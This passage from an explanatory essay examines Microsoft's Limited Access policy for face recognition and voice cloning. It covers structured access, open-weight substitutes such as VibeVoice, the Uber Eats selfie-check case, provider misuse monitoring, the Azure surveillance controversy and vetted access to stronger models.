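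Under the European Commission's guidelines, the workplace ban also protects job applicants, so a recruiter may not score them for contempt. Outside work and education, the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk but does not ban it. A shop could use it on customers if it told them and met the Act's other conditions, but using a Microsoft AI service to do this would break Microsoft's code of conduct.

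## What restricting access can and cannot prevent

Microsoft still sells face matching and voice cloning, so it has to prevent harm by choosing its customers and controlling how they use the technology. Researchers call this approach structured access, in which a developer offers a model's abilities through a controlled interface instead of releasing the model itself. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the fact that a model is both a file and a tool. Anyone who has the file can change it, copy it and pass it on, and the developer cannot take it back. A customer who only sends requests can use the tool without having the file.

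Shevlane distinguishes two kinds of control. Use controls determine who can use a system, for what purpose and with which functions. They can be built into the software, as when Azure refuses requests from unapproved subscriptions, or they can be procedural, like an application form. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from removing the use controls or building an equivalent system without them. Both kinds are easier when the model stays on the provider's computers, where the provider can also watch for violations, change the rules and cut customers off.

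Releasing most of a model and holding back a piece works badly. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the final code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Shevlane points out that the chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online had full use of it.

Structured access can prevent harm only if the people a provider refuses have few good substitutes. Applicants also have to be honest about their plans, and the provider has to be able to see what they do once approved and be willing to lose sales. Microsoft's policy meets each of these conditions only in part.

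### Where a refused customer can go

Microsoft's voice cloning now has very good substitutes. In January 2026, the Qwen Team released models that can copy a voice from three seconds of speech (*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, 2026). By comparison, the actor behind AT&T's Bugs Bunny recorded about 2,000 phrases and lines. The Qwen models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and their licence allows commercial use. In November 2026, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues released a voice cloning model small enough to run in real time on a laptop or smartphone, along with the code to train it (*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, 2026).

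A fraudster imitating someone's daughter on the phone can use one of these models without filling in a form, and no provider can revoke their access. Paid services may not be much of an obstacle either. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies lacked basic safeguards against unauthorised cloning. Those four only asked users to tick a box or make a similar declaration, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). A fifth, Descript, required a recorded consent statement, which the investigators said was easy to get around.

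Microsoft also relies on a recorded statement as evidence of the speaker's consent, but open-weight voice cloning may have made that evidence weaker than it was in 2021. Someone with only a politician's speeches could now try to generate the required sentence in the politician's voice. They would still have to pass Microsoft's vetting first, and Microsoft's software might detect the fake.

Restricting access can prevent some misuse by stopping people who would clone a voice on impulse but wouldn't install a model themselves. It also keeps Microsoft's own service from being used for fraud. The amount of fraud it prevents is hard to measure, because someone who uses another tool without applying to Microsoft never appears in its records.

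Face recognition has substitutes too. Amazon's Rekognition offered a similar range of face services in 2020 (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, 2020), although Google had declined to sell face recognition as a service because of the potential for abuse. But identifying a stranger requires a collection of named faces as well as software, and Azure Face customers have to supply the faces themselves. Police forces already have such collections in their arrest photographs, so if Microsoft refuses a force access, it only needs other software. Clearview AI has sold police both the software and the faces, using a database of photographs scraped from the internet. Microsoft prohibits its customers from building such a database, but it has no control over Clearview.

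### VibeVoice

Microsoft itself released one of the substitutes for its restricted voice-cloning service. On 25 August 2025 it released the code and weights of VibeVoice-TTS, a speech model that can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers, according to the *VibeVoice Technical Report* (2025). The model imitates the voice in a sample recording that the user supplies. People who downloaded VibeVoice did not need Microsoft's approval or the speaker's recorded consent, both of which Custom Neural Voice required.

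Eleven days later, Microsoft said in a notice on the *VibeVoice* (2025) project page that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the speech code. The notice did not describe the misuse. A copy of the project preserves the original wording, in which Microsoft (2025) said it had disabled the project until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible". The later wording omits that condition. The installation section in a copy of Microsoft's *VibeVoice-TTS* documentation reads "Disabled due to widespread misuse."

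By then other people had copied the code and the larger model. Microsoft's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face still had the weights of the smaller model, VibeVoice-1.5B, a year after their release.

Microsoft published VibeVoice as a research tool, and other researchers can study and improve an open model more easily than one behind an API. But Microsoft can suspend one dishonest Custom Neural Voice customer and continue serving the others. It couldn't do that with VibeVoice, so it had to remove the code for everyone, including honest researchers, and it still couldn't stop anyone who had a copy.

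In December 2025 Microsoft released a smaller, faster model with a fixed set of voices. It supplied those voices in a processed format to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and asked users who wanted a different voice to contact the team.

### Harm from an approved use

An applicant can lie about its purpose. Account teams and the threat of suspension give Microsoft some protection against this. But a customer can also tell the truth, get approval and still do harm.

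Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, started delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. In March 2020, the app began requiring couriers to take a selfie before they could work, using Microsoft's technology, according to HR Magazine's *Uber Eats driver wins payout for racially biased AI checks*. Uber Eats removed Manjang's account in 2021 after "continued mismatches", as Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver's biometric ID verification discrimination case* reported.

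Manjang brought a claim against Uber Eats that October for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation. The company tried to have the claim thrown out, but a judge refused after a hearing in May 2022 and largely confirmed the decision in September 2023 (Moss, 2024, *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim*). The two sides settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum. HR Magazine wrongly reported that a tribunal had ruled the checks discriminatory. The settlement came before the final hearing, so no tribunal decided whether the software was biased, according to the law firm BCLP's *UK HR Two Minute Monthly* (2024).

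Manjang got his job back. According to the BBC's *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, Microsoft had previously admitted that its face recognition software worked less well for people from ethnic minorities. Uber said its check included "robust human review". The head of Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission, which helped fund the claim, objected that nobody had told Manjang his account was being deactivated or given him an effective way to challenge the technology.

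Even a small error rate can seriously harm people who have to pass a check every day. Take a hypothetical courier who submits one selfie on each of 250 working days a year. If the software wrongly rejects 0.4% of genuine selfies, he can expect one false rejection a year. If the rate is 4% for people who look like him, he can expect ten, and a company that treats repeated failures as evidence of account sharing may dismiss him.

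Uber Eats introduced its identity check before Limited Access covered face recognition, but vetting would probably not have excluded it. Verifying someone's identity before giving them access to a service is an approved use, and Uber is a well-known company with an ordinary reason for wanting it. Rules about how customers use the software are more relevant. Microsoft now tells customers to provide another way to prove identity and requires human oversight of decisions with serious consequences. But Uber said it already had human review, so Microsoft would have to examine whether the reviewers reliably caught the software's mistakes, which an application form is unlikely to reveal.

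### What Microsoft can see

Javadi and colleagues, a Cambridge group with some funding from Microsoft, studied how a provider might detect misuse of the AI services it rents out. Providers charge by use, so they already count requests. The researchers suggested searching these and other records for signs of misuse, which they called misuse indicators. Their indicators for face and image services could also have innocent explanations, such as those in the last column:

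| Indicator | Possible misuse | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Very many requests to detect faces | Surveillance of a population | A popular photo app |
| Many faces in one image | Surveillance of a crowd | Group photographs |
| Many different faces over time | Surveillance of a population | A bank checking new customers |
| Repeated searches for one person | Tracking that person | A broadcaster searching its archive |
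| Protest placards in the images | Screening protesters | A newspaper sorting its pictures |

A bank and a broadcaster could both trigger an alert while keeping to an approved use. The researchers accepted that an indicator often shows only that a customer may deserve a closer look. They also proposed looking for sudden changes in a customer's behaviour, or for customers who behave differently from the rest. Limited Access should make these checks more informative, because Microsoft knows each customer's declared use. If a company registered to check new account holders and began searching for the same few people every day, Microsoft would have good reason to ask why.

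In a later study, *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse*, Javadi, Norval and colleagues grouped similar facial templates to estimate how many different people a service had processed. The results were promising, but the method requires the provider to keep or analyse biometric data. Microsoft deletes face features within a day, which protects the people in the pictures but makes it harder to count how many different faces a customer has processed over a month.

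European data protection law creates a similar conflict. Javadi and colleagues argued that a provider might need explicit consent from the people in the images before analysing them for misuse, but might be unable to identify those people without analysing the images. They also warned that, under the EU rules on online services at the time, a provider that discovered illegal activity could acquire a duty to stop it, so some might prefer to "play dumb". US law generally allows companies to monitor their services when necessary, according to LawAI, which studies AI law.

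A case involving the Israeli military shows how little a provider may know about what its customers do. The case involved ordinary Azure storage and AI services, not Limited Access. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that a military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) identifies the unit as Unit 8200, part of military intelligence. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

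Microsoft investigated without opening the customer's files. It examined its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* on 25 September that Microsoft had disabled certain services for a unit within Israel's defence ministry. He acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

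Microsoft had already conducted internal and external reviews that May. In a shareholder proposal, IPJC (2026) criticised the company because journalists, not its own human rights checks, had identified the misuse. Microsoft's defence is that customers, including hospitals and banks, need to know it won't read their files. That is a good reason not to inspect everything, but it means enforcing a ban on mass surveillance may depend on leaks.

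Microsoft can tell somewhat more about how customers use Azure Face than about how they use storage, because its software processes every image and it knows which function the customer requested. But it may not know where the camera was or what happened to the person in the image afterwards. It probably knows even less when customers run an AI service in a disconnected container on their own hardware.

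### Whether Microsoft will turn business away

Microsoft has given up some business, including the emotion tools and sales to US police. In the Israeli case, it disabled services that a government customer was already using.

However, Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with other software, cloud services and AI, including translation. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and other groups urged the company to suspend all business that contributed to serious abuses. The withdrawal may not have stopped the surveillance. Microsoft's final account of the affair, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, refers to press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud.

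The managed-customer rule creates a conflict of interest. Microsoft's account team may know a customer well enough to notice a suspicious request, but customers with account teams are likely to be among those Microsoft most wants to keep. The customers it turns away automatically are mostly smaller. Staff therefore need a way to raise concerns outside the sales relationship. Microsoft has created an anonymous channel for employees to report them, and in June 2026 it said it was strengthening its checks before signing contracts related to national security, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026).

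### Who checks Microsoft's decisions

Microsoft's registration page for Azure Face leaves the approval of customers to the company's "sole discretion". The page gives no figures for applications, refusals or withdrawn approvals, and describes no way to appeal. Without such figures, an outsider cannot tell whether Microsoft refuses half of all applicants or almost none. Microsoft could publish totals without naming any customer, and it has already published the number of Sensitive Uses reviews it carried out.

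The managed-customer rule also shuts out companies with harmless plans. A small gym that wants members to enter without a card may have to buy from an approved vendor instead of building its own system, even though Microsoft's list of approved uses includes this one. Microsoft could hardly investigate every small business with an Azure account, so the rule makes vetting manageable, but it also favours large companies.

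Restricting access may hinder independent research. Outsiders found unequal error rates in Microsoft's gender tool and a racial gap in its emotion scores by running photographs through the services. Testing face matching the same way would now require Microsoft's approval, and its lists of approved uses don't include independent testing. Microsoft could approve such studies, but it would then be choosing who audits its product.

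Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access gives developers too much power. He replied in part that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, as governments already do when they ban shops from selling alcohol to children. They could also require developers to give outside researchers a minimum level of access. This is a good answer for structured access in general, but under Limited Access Microsoft still decides which customers to approve.

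Shevlane also doubts that releasing AI to everyone would spread power evenly. He compares it to making handcuffs widely available, which mostly helps the police because they have the legal authority to use them. Likewise, an employee can't simply decide to put the boss under AI surveillance. If Microsoft sold face recognition to everyone again, shops and employers with cameras would gain a new power, while the people walking past those cameras would have no more say than before.

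### Vetted access to stronger models

AI companies now use similar arrangements for models that could help someone attack computer networks or misuse biology. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic announced two versions of the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

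Under Anthropic's arrangement for Mythos, as under Limited Access, the provider keeps the model and considers who the applicant is and what work it does. Both are vulnerable to a dishonest employee at an honest organisation. But a company without access to Mythos can still use Fable for most work, whereas an unapproved Azure Face customer cannot match faces at all. Anthropic's arrangement is closer to Microsoft's rule for Azure OpenAI, where anyone can use most models but customers need approval to turn off the content filters.

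Anthropic's restriction also gives defenders more time. The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones, and vetted defenders can use those months to find and fix security flaws before attackers have a comparable model. Restricting voice cloning no longer provides that time, because anyone can already download a capable model.

A request to a language model may also reveal more about its purpose than a face-matching request, which can consist of little more than two photographs. Someone asking for help with a cyberattack usually has to describe the target or the task. But a security team testing its own network and a criminal breaking into it may ask for the same thing, so the provider still needs to know who is asking.
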